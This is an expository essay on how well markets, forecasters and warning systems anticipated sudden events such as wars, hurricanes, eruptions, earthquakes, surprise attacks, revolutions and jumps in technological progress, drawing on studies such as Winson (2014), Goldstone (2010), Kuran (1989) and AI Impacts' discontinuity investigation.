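Other results in the study fit the idea that investors use what they know. Prices fell by about 1.5 points in countries that had been free of such conflict for ten years, and hardly at all in countries that had fought in every one of those years. They fell by 1.95 points when the violence was within 25 miles of the capital, compared with 0.53 when it was further away. Conflicts that had received more press coverage in the weeks before they broke out caused smaller falls.

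### What would prove one

To show that investors underestimate war, a researcher would have to include the crises that ended peacefully. Suppose 20 of the 100 crises in the example had ended in war while investors were paying 99. Investors would have lost 380 points on the wars and gained 80 on the peaceful crises, an average loss of 3 points per bond. Anyone could then have made money by selling the bonds of threatened states. A persistent loss like this across all threats would be evidence of bad forecasting.

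Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2022) collected 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds from 1815 to 2016. Real returns averaged more than 6% a year, including defaults and major wars, which was 3 to 4 percentage points more than on American or British government bonds. Investors as a group were well paid for risk, so they probably did not ignore disasters altogether. But this average covers every country in every year, and investors could still have misjudged the few states about to go to war. The threats in the index of Federle and colleagues would be a better sample for testing this, because a threat may or may not be followed by war.

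Researchers also need to separate the risk of war from other influences on yields. Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2026), in *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?*, found that holders of American and British government debt lost heavily in wars over three centuries, partly through unexpected inflation. The yield on a bond in the government's own currency can therefore rise because investors fear inflation, even if they are sure the government will repay them. Bonds in a foreign currency avoid most of this problem. A disaster can also raise bond prices if frightened investors buy bonds for safety. Margalef's estimates for the first quarter of 2020, when Covid-19 spread, show bond prices falling on average but rising in a few countries.

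The slow fall in bond prices after a conflict breaks out does not by itself show that investors made a mistake, even though selling on the first day would have avoided most of the loss. Rexer and colleagues included only real conflicts in their sample. On the first day, investors had to consider that the reports might be exaggerated or the incident isolated, and prices may have recovered quickly after similar incidents that did not become conflicts. The comparison needs to include those incidents, just as statistical models of conflict need data on countries that stayed at peace.

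The growth forecasts pass this test of fairness because they cover both good and bad years. Their revisions are predictable, which is an error. But correcting it by making larger revisions would give forecasters little extra warning of a recession, because they had usually not yet revised their forecasts in April of the year before.

In the study of 313 outbreaks, bond prices in the affected countries moved in step with those of other countries until the day government forces started fighting. The number of news articles about the conflicts was also flat over the preceding month. Investors may have correctly priced the risk as a small, steady chance of conflict, but an embassy watching bond prices would still have had no warning.

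## Early-warning systems for natural disasters and civil conflict

Weather services, volcano observatories and conflict researchers routinely issue explicit warnings, whereas growth forecasts and bond prices reflect the chance of a sudden break only indirectly. Researchers can therefore count the events these warnings caught and the false alarms, and measure how much lead time the warnings gave.

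### Hurricanes

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and maximum wind speed of each Atlantic storm up to five days ahead. After the season, it checks the forecasts against what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table compares the centre's average errors with those of a simple statistical model that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms.

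| Lead time | Position error, centre | Position error, simple model | Wind speed error, centre | Wind speed error, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 300 km | 812 km | 38 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 3 days | 158 km | 544 km | 29 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 2 days | 99 km | 353 km | 25 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 1 day | 60 km | 165 km | 17 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 12 hours | 37 km | 77 km | 11 km/h | 15 km/h |

The centre's position error falls by a factor of eight between its five-day and 12-hour forecasts. The simple model's error falls by a factor of more than ten, because a storm can't travel far in 12 hours. Much of the narrowing is therefore automatic, like the improvement in Ann's volcano forecasts as the deadline approached. The centre's skill is the amount by which it improves on the simple model. Its position error is 63% lower at five days, 72% lower at two days and 52% lower at 12 hours.

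Errors in forecasts of a storm's position one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind was more accurate than the centre at short range. On the storms that both forecast, its average error three days ahead was 123 km, compared with 151 km for the centre.

The centre also shows its uncertainty by drawing a cone around each predicted track, wide enough that two thirds of the centre's errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the cone's radius is 370 km at five days and 46 km at 12 hours. Economic forecasters might have been less overconfident about distant years if they had set their ranges this way. However, the cone is the same size for every storm in an ocean, so it doesn't show which storms are unusually hard to predict.

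Wind speed is harder to forecast than position, mainly because some storms strengthen suddenly. Rapid intensification is an increase in a storm's maximum winds of at least 56 km/h (30 knots) within 24 hours. There were 23 such episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of the forecasts. Wind speed errors three days ahead were 45% above the average for the previous five years, while position errors were 5% below it. The simple model's wind speed errors rose even more, so the season was unusually difficult. The centre's wind speed forecasts five days ahead were on average 16 km/h too low.

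Hurricane Erick intensified rapidly before it hit southern Mexico in June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center underestimated how much it would strengthen. The centre did much better with Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October. It gave almost three days' notice that Melissa, still weak at the time, would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class. The centre's director, quoted in WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*, said it had never before forecast a Category 5 from such a low starting intensity. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, puts the error in Melissa's predicted track four days before landfall at only 20 km. Forecasters can now predict some rapid intensification, but much less reliably than a storm's path.

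Predicting the path of a storm is also easier than predicting whether one will form. The centre gives each area of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone. Its two-day forecasts for the Atlantic were well calibrated from 2023 to 2025. In its seven-day forecasts, storms formed more often than predicted across most of the probability range.

### Volcanoes

Volcano observatories publish alert levels, usually on a scale of a few steps from normal activity to an imminent or ongoing eruption. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared these levels with the dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. Observatories had raised the alert before 38 of the eruptions, about a fifth, and to a suitably high level before only 10. They raised it after the eruption began in 76 cases and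 did not raise it at all in 75. In the other five, they raised it but lowered it again before the eruption.

A third of all alerts were not followed by an eruption within 30 days. But 76 of the alerts were late and so could not be false. Of the other 102, about 59 were false alarms, which is more than half.

Winson and colleagues count the 59 alerts with no eruption as appropriate because the volcanoes were restless, and magma can rise towards the surface and then stop. They advise observatories to raise alerts more freely, because missed and late alerts far outnumber the five that observatories lowered too early. But the 59 alerts also matter to a town deciding whether to evacuate, and raising alerts more freely would probably add to their number.

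The poor average comes partly from small eruptions. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were in the smallest size classes, and some small steam explosions have few or no detectable signs. Observatories raised the alert beforehand for about 30% of the larger eruptions. They also gave advance alerts for 29% of eruptions at volcanoes with a closed vent, where rising magma has to break through rock and causes earthquakes, compared with 15% at those with an open vent.

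Equipment appears to matter even more. Observatories raised the alert before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers plus instruments to measure ground movement or gas. Countries may install more instruments at volcanoes whose signals are easier to interpret or that are more dangerous to people, so the instruments might not explain the whole difference.

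To people living nearby, an open volcano that has frequent small explosions and no instruments may therefore seem much like the earlier example of a volcano with a constant hazard rate. A closed volcano with good instruments is more like the dam example, except that nobody knows the exact threshold for an eruption.

### Earthquakes

Seismologists understand what causes earthquakes. Slow movements of the Earth's crust build up strain along a fault until it slips. Seismologists also have long records from which to estimate average rates. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043 at 72%. If the hazard rate is constant, that is about 4% a year and less than 0.1% in any given week. The long-term risk is high enough to justify strong buildings, but the weekly risk is too low to justify evacuating a city.

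The best-known attempt at a more precise earthquake forecast took place at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. The standard deviation of the intervals was about a third of the average, which suggests that strain builds up to a threshold before each earthquake. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast with about 95% confidence that the next one would come by 1993, and scientists installed a dense network of instruments to record any warning signs.

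The earthquake came in September 2004, 38 years after the previous one and outside the narrow range of dates that had been forecast. The apparent regularity was weak evidence because it rested on only five intervals. The instruments were in the right place and working, but they recorded no clear precursor in the days before the earthquake.

Modern earthquake warning systems wait until an earthquake has begun, so they don't have to predict when one will start. Sensors near the source detect the first, weaker waves, and a computer sends an alert that can reach people further away seconds before the strong shaking does. That is long enough to stop a train, and because the lead time is short, a false alarm causes little disruption.

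### What 80% accuracy means for a rare event

Suppose a model forecasts civil war one year ahead, and war breaks out in 2% of peaceful countries each year. The model flags 80% of the countries where war is about to break out, and wrongly flags 20% of those that will stay at peace. Out of 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), 20 are followed by war, and the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 followed by peace. So 16 of its 212 alarms are correct, or about one in 13.

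The model is useful because a flagged country has a 7.5% chance of war, compared with 2% on average. But more than nine in ten alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct while the model still caught 80% of wars, it would have to wrongly flag only 1.6% of quiet years, down from 20%.

These numbers are close to the record of a real model. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, built it to forecast civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reports 141 crises in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a rate of 1.9%. The model uses just four variables: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries are in conflict, and whether the state discriminates against a minority.

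The model was tested by supposing that an analyst had it in 1994 and, for each of the next ten years, used only earlier data to rank every stable country by risk and flag the top fifth.

| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Crisis began | Country stayed stable | Share with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 crises (86%) and left 81% of stable country-years unflagged, but only about one alarm in 14 was correct. The average uncertainty about a country-year, measured by p(1−p), fell by less than 5%, from 0.0166 to 0.0158. By the formula linking movement to warning, the average forecast before a crisis would have been only 6%.

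The model's other results can look much stronger because crises were overrepresented in the sample used to build it. Goldstone and colleagues compared each crisis with three stable country-years from the same region and period, so a quarter of their cases were crises. In that sample, 87% of the cases in the highest-risk tenth had a crisis two years later. In the test on all countries, where crises were rare, the highest-risk tenth contained 14 crises in about 125 country-years, or 11%.

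The model's forecasts become only slightly more accurate as a crisis approaches. It was slightly more accurate with data from one year before a crisis than from two years before, and still about 75% accurate with data from four years before. Government type and infant mortality usually change slowly, so the model can identify countries with a high hazard rate but gives little idea of the year in which a crisis will begin.

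The hazard rate itself may change. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over a longer period and found that its accuracy had peaked in the years that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test. It performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

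### First outbreaks in peaceful countries

Predicting that a war will restart is much easier than predicting a first one. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied about 190 countries month by month, counting any month with a death from armed conflict as a month of conflict. Just after a conflict ends, the chance that it will resume the following month is close to 40%. Almost 90% of outbreaks happen within two years of the previous conflict. In countries that have been at peace for more than ten years, the chance of an outbreak is about 0.2% a month.

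They trained a model on the conflict record and more than four million newspaper articles, and tested it on each month from 2005 to 2020 using only data available before that month. They scored it with the same ranking measure used for the beehives, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Score, all outbreaks | Score, countries at peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Time since past conflicts | 0.92 | 0.53 |
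| Newspaper articles | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Forecasts based only on when a country last had a war are almost as good as any for outbreaks in general, but hardly better than guessing for countries that have been peaceful for ten years. In those countries, all of the forecasting model's skill comes from the news. Newspapers write almost twice as much about terrorism in the month before a first outbreak as in quiet months, and less about subjects such as trade and the economy. Some of the warning therefore comes from a decline in ordinary news, which a reader looking only for reports of violence would miss.

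A model that scores 0.79 is still far from a reliable alarm when outbreaks are this rare. Suppose it caught 80% of first outbreaks and flagged 20% of quiet months, which is better than a score of 0.79 would normally allow. At a monthly outbreak rate of 0.2%, only about one alarm in 126 would be correct, compared with one in 13 at a rate of 2%.

Mueller and Rauh show that even such weak warnings might be worth acting on. They suppose that a war costs $100 billion and that trying to prevent one costs $1 billion a month and works one time in four. Intervening then pays off whenever the chance of war is above 4%. If prevention works only one time in 20, the chance must be above 20%. These assumptions are illustrative, but they show that the alarm threshold depends as much on how well the response works as on the forecast. With the more effective intervention, about one in six of the model's alarms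 would have come just before an outbreak. That figure includes countries with recent wars, where forecasting is easiest.

In Tunisia and Cameroon, the model's forecast was above the alarm threshold for a long time before violence began. In Lesotho, it rose during a political crisis in August 2014 that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt. That alarm counts as false because the conflict database recorded no outbreak, though it arguably reflected a real danger. In Belarus, violence began in August 2020 without a warning.

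### Forecasting wars that are already under way

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, produces the best-known public conflict forecasts. Each month, it forecasts how many people will die in armed conflicts up to three years ahead. According to its makers' press release, *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (ReliefWeb, 2025), it correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Large wars often last for years, so copying the previous year's list would also get many of them right.

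The system's forecasts of deaths tend to be too low when a war is at its worst. In late 2025, it forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, compared with about 59,600 so far in 2025, and 4,300 in Sudan, compared with about 7,200. Its makers say its forecasts lean towards caution. The forecast for Sudan more than doubled in one month as the fighting got worse. Much like consensus forecasts of economic growth, the system's forecasts move towards extreme outcomes as evidence builds up.

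Other researchers have found that much of ViEWS's skill comes from predicting that past violence will continue. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a far simpler model that uses only past patterns of conflict. Over a 36-month test, only the best version of ViEWS beat it, and by a small margin, while the simple model did better over the first three months. The simple model ranked places by danger very well, scoring 0.93 on the ranking measure, but many of its alarms were false. Its average precision, which reflects how many alarms are correct as the threshold is lowered, was only 0.27.

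*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only seven had that many. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. Such a forecast would help an aid agency decide where to keep supplies, but it gives little warning of fighting in a new place.

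### What the systems with real lead time have in common

The most useful warning systems measure something that changes before the event, have many past cases to learn from, and rely on a known mechanism linking the change to the event. Hurricane forecasters have all of these. Satellites and aircraft measure the storm and the winds that steer it, physics explains how the winds move it, and the US National Hurricane Center could check 1,824 twelve-hour forecasts from 2020 to 2024. Its position forecasts are more accurate when American coastal warnings are in force, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to the extra measurements available then.

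Seismologists know the mechanism of earthquakes and have long records of them, but without a measurable change beforehand, they can estimate only the hazard rate, not the date. Volcanic unrest is a useful precursor even though many episodes end without an eruption. About four in ten of the advance volcanic alerts were followed by an eruption, whereas one in 14 of the political instability model's flags was correct.

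Conflict researchers have plenty of past cases, but the strongest precursor they have found is earlier fighting, which can't help predict a first outbreak. Past cases also become less useful if the causes of conflict change, as Bowlsby and colleagues found. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem because the laws that govern steering winds stay the same.

The speed at which a precursor changes also limits the lead time. The winds that steer a hurricane allow useful forecasts several days ahead, unrest at a volcano may begin days or months before an eruption, and an earthquake's first seismic waves arrive seconds before the strong ones. Infant mortality, which is used to forecast civil conflict, changes over years, so it can help a government choose which countries to watch but not when to evacuate its embassy staff.

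## Case histories of surprise attacks and revolutions

Statistics on warning systems give the number of false alarms but don't explain why people who saw the signs decided to do nothing. Historians can often work this out from the cables, memos and diaries those people left.

Case histories leave out similar crises that came to nothing, and hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, noticed that people soon forget their state of mind before an event. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965), she found the mood before the Cuban missile crisis, only three years earlier, almost as hard to recall as the mood before Japan's attack in 1941.

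In *Strategic Surprise*, Gat (2024) lists 13 surprise attacks that opened wars in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 caught the defender unprepared. Gat says the list includes every attempt and thinks historians are unlikely to have overlooked any failures. If a fifth of such attempts failed, 13 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 18.

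A government that sees troops gathering on its border needs to know how often such a build-up ends in an attack. Gat accepts that many build-ups are only threats, but the list leaves those out.

### Pearl Harbor

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. According to Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, several government agencies held relevant information, but nobody put it together. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. Some was lost in the noise, meaning the many signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southwards or into Siberia. The book's foreword attributes the failure to a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for a few familiar dangers.

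Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, estimated what a careful analyst could have concluded before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Using documents that American officers wrote before the attack, they assigned probabilities to the next target of Japan's aircraft carriers. For the end of November 1941, they estimated a probability of 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines and 9.5% for Oahu.

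American radio stations had last picked up signals from the carriers on 26 November. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that they were in their home ports, but carriers crossing the open Pacific would also keep silent. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore set the probability of silence at 80% both in home ports and on the open Pacific, and at 50% near the possible targets. Each silent day lowered the estimated probability of an attack on the nearby Philippines and slightly raised that of an attack on distant Hawaii. Even so, their estimate for 6 December was only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days.

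The analyst is 95% sure that the carriers will attack American forces, but expects the attack in the wrong place. On the eve of the attack, the forecast for Oahu is wrong but narrow, with an uncertainty of only 0.024.

In the model, the analyst should issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though the probability is still too small to see on the researchers' chart. They assume that a surprise attack there would be 100,000 times as harmful as an alert, so a probability of 0.001% is enough to justify one. They found no record of how officers compared the harm of an attack with that of an alert, so they relied on their own sense of history, already knowing that the attack had happened. With such a low threshold, almost every alarm would be false, and a fleet that spent months on alert would have little time to train.

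### Warnings that leaders did not believe

Wohlstetter's account suggests that Pearl Harbor might have gone differently if someone had pieced together the intelligence. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. The two accounts lead to different remedies, since sharing information better won't help if leaders already have it and dismiss it.

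The 1973 war fits Betts's argument well. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, Yom Kippur, after Israeli intelligence had watched their armies gather for weeks. Israeli analysts had an innocent explanation for each build-up. They thought Syria feared an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September. They thought Egypt was holding another exercise along the Suez Canal, as it had for years.

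Because these explanations were reasonable, the build-ups were weak evidence of war. Suppose the chance of war in any given autumn is 2%, and that Egypt masses troops before every war but also in 80% of peaceful autumns. An analyst who sees the troops should raise the probability of war only to about 2.5%.

The United States had more direct evidence and also discounted it. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) reports that American agencies had a great deal of intelligence pointing to a probable attack. But Israel was so much stronger that an attack seemed illogical, and officials assumed until the end that the Arab states would be deterred.

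Israel's forecast moved in the wrong direction before the October 1973 attack. According to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), the Israeli command had considered an attack more likely in May than it did in October. After no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. The note relies on a private communication from the historian Michael Handel, so the evidence is thin, but it shows how a false alarm can weaken the next warning. Elazar's colleagues had little reason to trust him less, since even well-judged alarms are often false.

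Gat describes how Eli Zeira, who led Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later illustrated the difficulty of predicting war by imagining two parrots, one that predicts war every day and one that predicts peace every day. After thousands of quiet days, most people would believe the second parrot. If war comes once in 5,000 days, the second parrot's average Brier score is 0.0002, which is almost perfect, although it never gives a warning.

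Betts's argument, like Gat's list, is weakened by leaving out the warnings that leaders were right to ignore. In the 1978 article, Betts argues that ambiguous evidence makes certainty impossible and that most proposed reforms, such as always planning for the worst case, create new problems.

### Revolutions that surprised the revolutionaries

An invasion's planners usually know its date, but the leaders of a revolution often know no more than anyone else about when it will start. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives examples from France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1978–79.

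In a speech in Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that revolution would come to Russia only after his generation had died. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder but "nothing serious". In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

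Kuran, an economist, explains these surprises by the difference between what people want and what they say in public. Suppose a person's private opinion x runs from 0 (fully for the government) to 1 (fully for the opposition), and a share S of the population publicly supports the opposition. In the model, the person compares two sums:

- the benefit of siding with the government, f(1−S) + N(1−x)
- the benefit of siding with the opposition, F(S) + N(x)

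The terms f and F are the rewards of belonging to each side, which grow with that side's public support, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. The person ignores the benefits of a change of government, because their own choice hardly affects whether it happens. As S rises, the second sum grows and the first shrinks, until the person switches sides at a threshold value of S. This threshold is lower for people who dislike the government more.

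Someone who hates the government may support it in public for years, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Since almost everyone does this, nobody knows how many others would join a protest.

### A town of ten people

Each row of the table describes a town of ten people. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. The first two rows are a smaller version of an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*.

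| Thresholds | Average threshold | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the first town, one person protests alone because everyone else needs to see at least two people protesting before they join. If one resident's threshold drops from 2 to 1, perhaps after an insult from a policeman, the first town has the same thresholds as the second. That resident joins the lone protester, the two of them bring in a third, and soon all ten are protesting.

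An observer who counted protesters the day before would have seen one in each town. A secret survey of opinions wouldn't have helped much, since the averages are almost equal. In the last town, everyone is nearly ready to protest, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that the resident's threshold drops. The revolution then has a constant hazard rate, and even an observer who knew all ten thresholds could not narrow the date. Once the protests begin, they give some warning, but it is ambiguous, because three people are protesting at some point in both the second and third towns, and in the third town the protest never grows further.

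The growing protests in East Germany in 1989 gave observers weeks of warning that something was happening, but observers could not know whether the protests would stall or how the government would respond. According to The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall*, the weekly rallies in Leipzig grew from a few hundred people to as many as half a million by early November. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Protests in Hungary and the opposition's election victory in Poland earlier that year also encouraged East Germans, so people across the region may have become willing to protest with fewer others already taking part.

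The Nation's article credits activists with the change, rather than impersonal historical forces. This fits Kuran's model, in which leaders are unusually good at noticing and exposing a government's weakness. But even they may not know which protest will start the cascade.

Some governments collected information about private opinion and kept it secret. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) quotes a warning to researchers, printed in every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion, that the bulletin was not even for their "friends and acquaintances". Outsiders with access to such surveys would have known more about discontent, but would still not have known people's thresholds.

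### Will revolutions always surprise?

Kuran concludes in the 1991 article that revolutions will inevitably keep surprising the world, and repeats the claim in the title of *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* applies the same reasoning to the Arab uprisings, which spread after a Tunisian vegetable seller set himself on fire. It argues that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their political views.

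Macy and Evtushenko question how much of the unpredictability comes from thresholds. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, so one missing person can stop a movement. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 in which people sometimes act out of character. At the lower level of randomness they used, someone whose threshold is one person short of being met has a 45% chance of protesting in each round, and someone 20 short has about a 2% chance. Movements in these groups rarely got stuck because of one missing person, and the result depended more on how much people wanted change.

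This makes it easier to predict whether a group will rise up, provided the forecaster knows what its members want. It helps less with predicting the date, since a movement that needs a chance first step can start at any time. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such chance beginnings may explain surprises like the Arab uprisings. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast a real revolution. The sociologist Chazel, who reviewed arguments that revolutions are unpredictable, also finds some merit in them because it is so uncertain whether discontent will turn into organised protest.

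Kuran deliberately studied only unexpected revolutions, so his historical evidence doesn't show that every revolution is a surprise either. He accepts that other political changes, such as those brought about by long civil wars, come gradually.

People can also foresee a collapse and get the date wrong. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, whom Kuran cites, published *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?*, but the country lasted until 1991.

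### The invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Most case histories contain no dated probabilities, so readers have to guess how likely people thought an event was. Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is an exception, because Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the site's forecasts of whether Russia would invade in 2022.

| Date | Forecast | Uncertainty, p(1−p) | Days before the invasion |
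|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.23 | 74 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.25 | 37 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.23 | 12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.19 | 5 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.10 | 2 |

The forecast had passed 50% by 18 January, 37 days before the invasion. An embassy that set its alarm at 50% would have had at least that long to evacuate, but one that waited for 75% might have had only five days. The uncertainty stayed close to its maximum for two months and fell well below it only in the last few days, but the forecast was useful long before then. However, one correct warning doesn't show that the site is calibrated.

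The forecast covered all of 2022, so it did not indicate when in the year an invasion was likely. If the risk had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, 52% on 18 January would have meant only about an 8% chance of an invasion by 24 February. On 6 February, a Metaculus user, johnnycaffeine (2022), opened a question about when Russia or the United Nations would acknowledge an invasion. The final community forecast was 25 February, one day after the actual date.

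These forecasters had unusually good information because the US government made its warnings public. The question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021) opened on 10 December. Its introduction already mentioned an American intelligence report that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops, possibly as soon as early 2022. In the days before the war, American officials said an invasion was imminent and named a date, which Russia then postponed by two days, according to Gat. He suspects the information came from a senior source inside the Russian government or army. If so, the forecasters succeeded partly because they believed the American warnings.

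Many well-informed people did not expect Russia to invade Ukraine in 2022. Ukrainian officials thought Russia was using its troops to apply pressure, and Gat heard all but one of the Israeli experts he followed predict no invasion. Stalin had also partly interpreted the German build-up of 1941 as a way to apply pressure, and in 1990 the United States and Kuwait thought Iraq was only trying to force Kuwait to give up a disputed oil field.

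Markets also moved before the invasion, but it is less clear how well they predicted it. Insight Prediction, where people bet real money, gave an invasion a 78% chance on the eve of the war, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). Its founder apologised for the inaccuracy, although the market had rated an invasion as likely. Economania's *The Russo-Ukrainian Crisis* summarises a study that found stock markets pricing in the war from 6 January, about 50 days ahead. The researchers looked for the date when each country's share prices began moving towards their level at the outbreak, which they took as the wartime value. They would need to run the same test on crises that ended peacefully to show that this was a forecast of war. Ukrainian bond prices, by contrast, implied a fairly low chance of war until the invasion itself.

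### Failing to foresee and failing to respond

A government fails to foresee an attack if its forecast stays below its alarm threshold, and fails to respond if the forecast crosses the threshold and it does nothing. Governments rarely set a threshold in advance, so the same record can fit either description. For example, a 2.5% forecast of an attack on Oahu counts as a failure of foresight if the threshold is 50%. It counts as a failure to respond at the 0.001% threshold in Blum and Paté-Cornell's example, because the fleet should already have been on alert.

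In 1973, Israeli analysts did not expect war. When a well-placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, warned Israel the night before the attack, the army mobilised but kept its tanks back from their forward positions on the Egyptian front until it was too late. Commanders feared that Egypt would mistake the move for preparation for an Israeli attack. Doran's *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* argues that earlier knowledge might have changed little, since Israeli leaders would still have underestimated the attack and were bound by decisions they had made three years before. Tikvah's *No Surprise* (2023) replies that the historical evidence contradicts the claim that surprise made no real difference.

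Gat's account of the Syrian front is some evidence that preparing for an enemy's strength can work even when the forecast is wrong. In the days before the war, the intelligence service still expected peace, but the army raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 because of what the Syrian forces there were capable of. It had also moved a reserve brigade's camp closer to the front during an alert earlier that year. Gat credits these two measures with saving the Golan Heights.

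Before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, it had rehearsed a large border crossing in exercises that appeared on television. Israeli intelligence thought the exercises were meant to keep Hamas fighters ready and motivated. Israeli agencies received signs and reports during the night before the attack, but the troops on the border did not even go on a standard dawn alert. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' political priorities reinforced the prevailing view when the two agreed, and overrode estimates of a high probability of war when they conflicted. If that is right, a better forecast might not have been enough to prepare Israel for the attack.

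Israel had a more accurate picture of what Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon, could do across the northern border. But Gat writes that the army was relying on intelligence to warn it exactly when an attack would come, and had stationed far fewer defenders there than it would have needed if an attack came without warning.

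## Breakthroughs in the history of technology

Inventors often publish what they are working on, unlike armies planning a surprise attack. There are also long records of the speeds, heights and temperatures that technologies have reached. Researchers can use these records to count how often progress has jumped, and then ask whether the people closest to the work expected the jumps.

### How often technology has jumped

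AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The research group wanted to know how likely abrupt progress is in AI. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers asked on social media, offered a reward and searched for images of steep graphs to gather about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. They then studied some of the cases for which they could find data.

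They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

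*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of more than ten years, which came from 63 events. It describes one by one the ten events that caused a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
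| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
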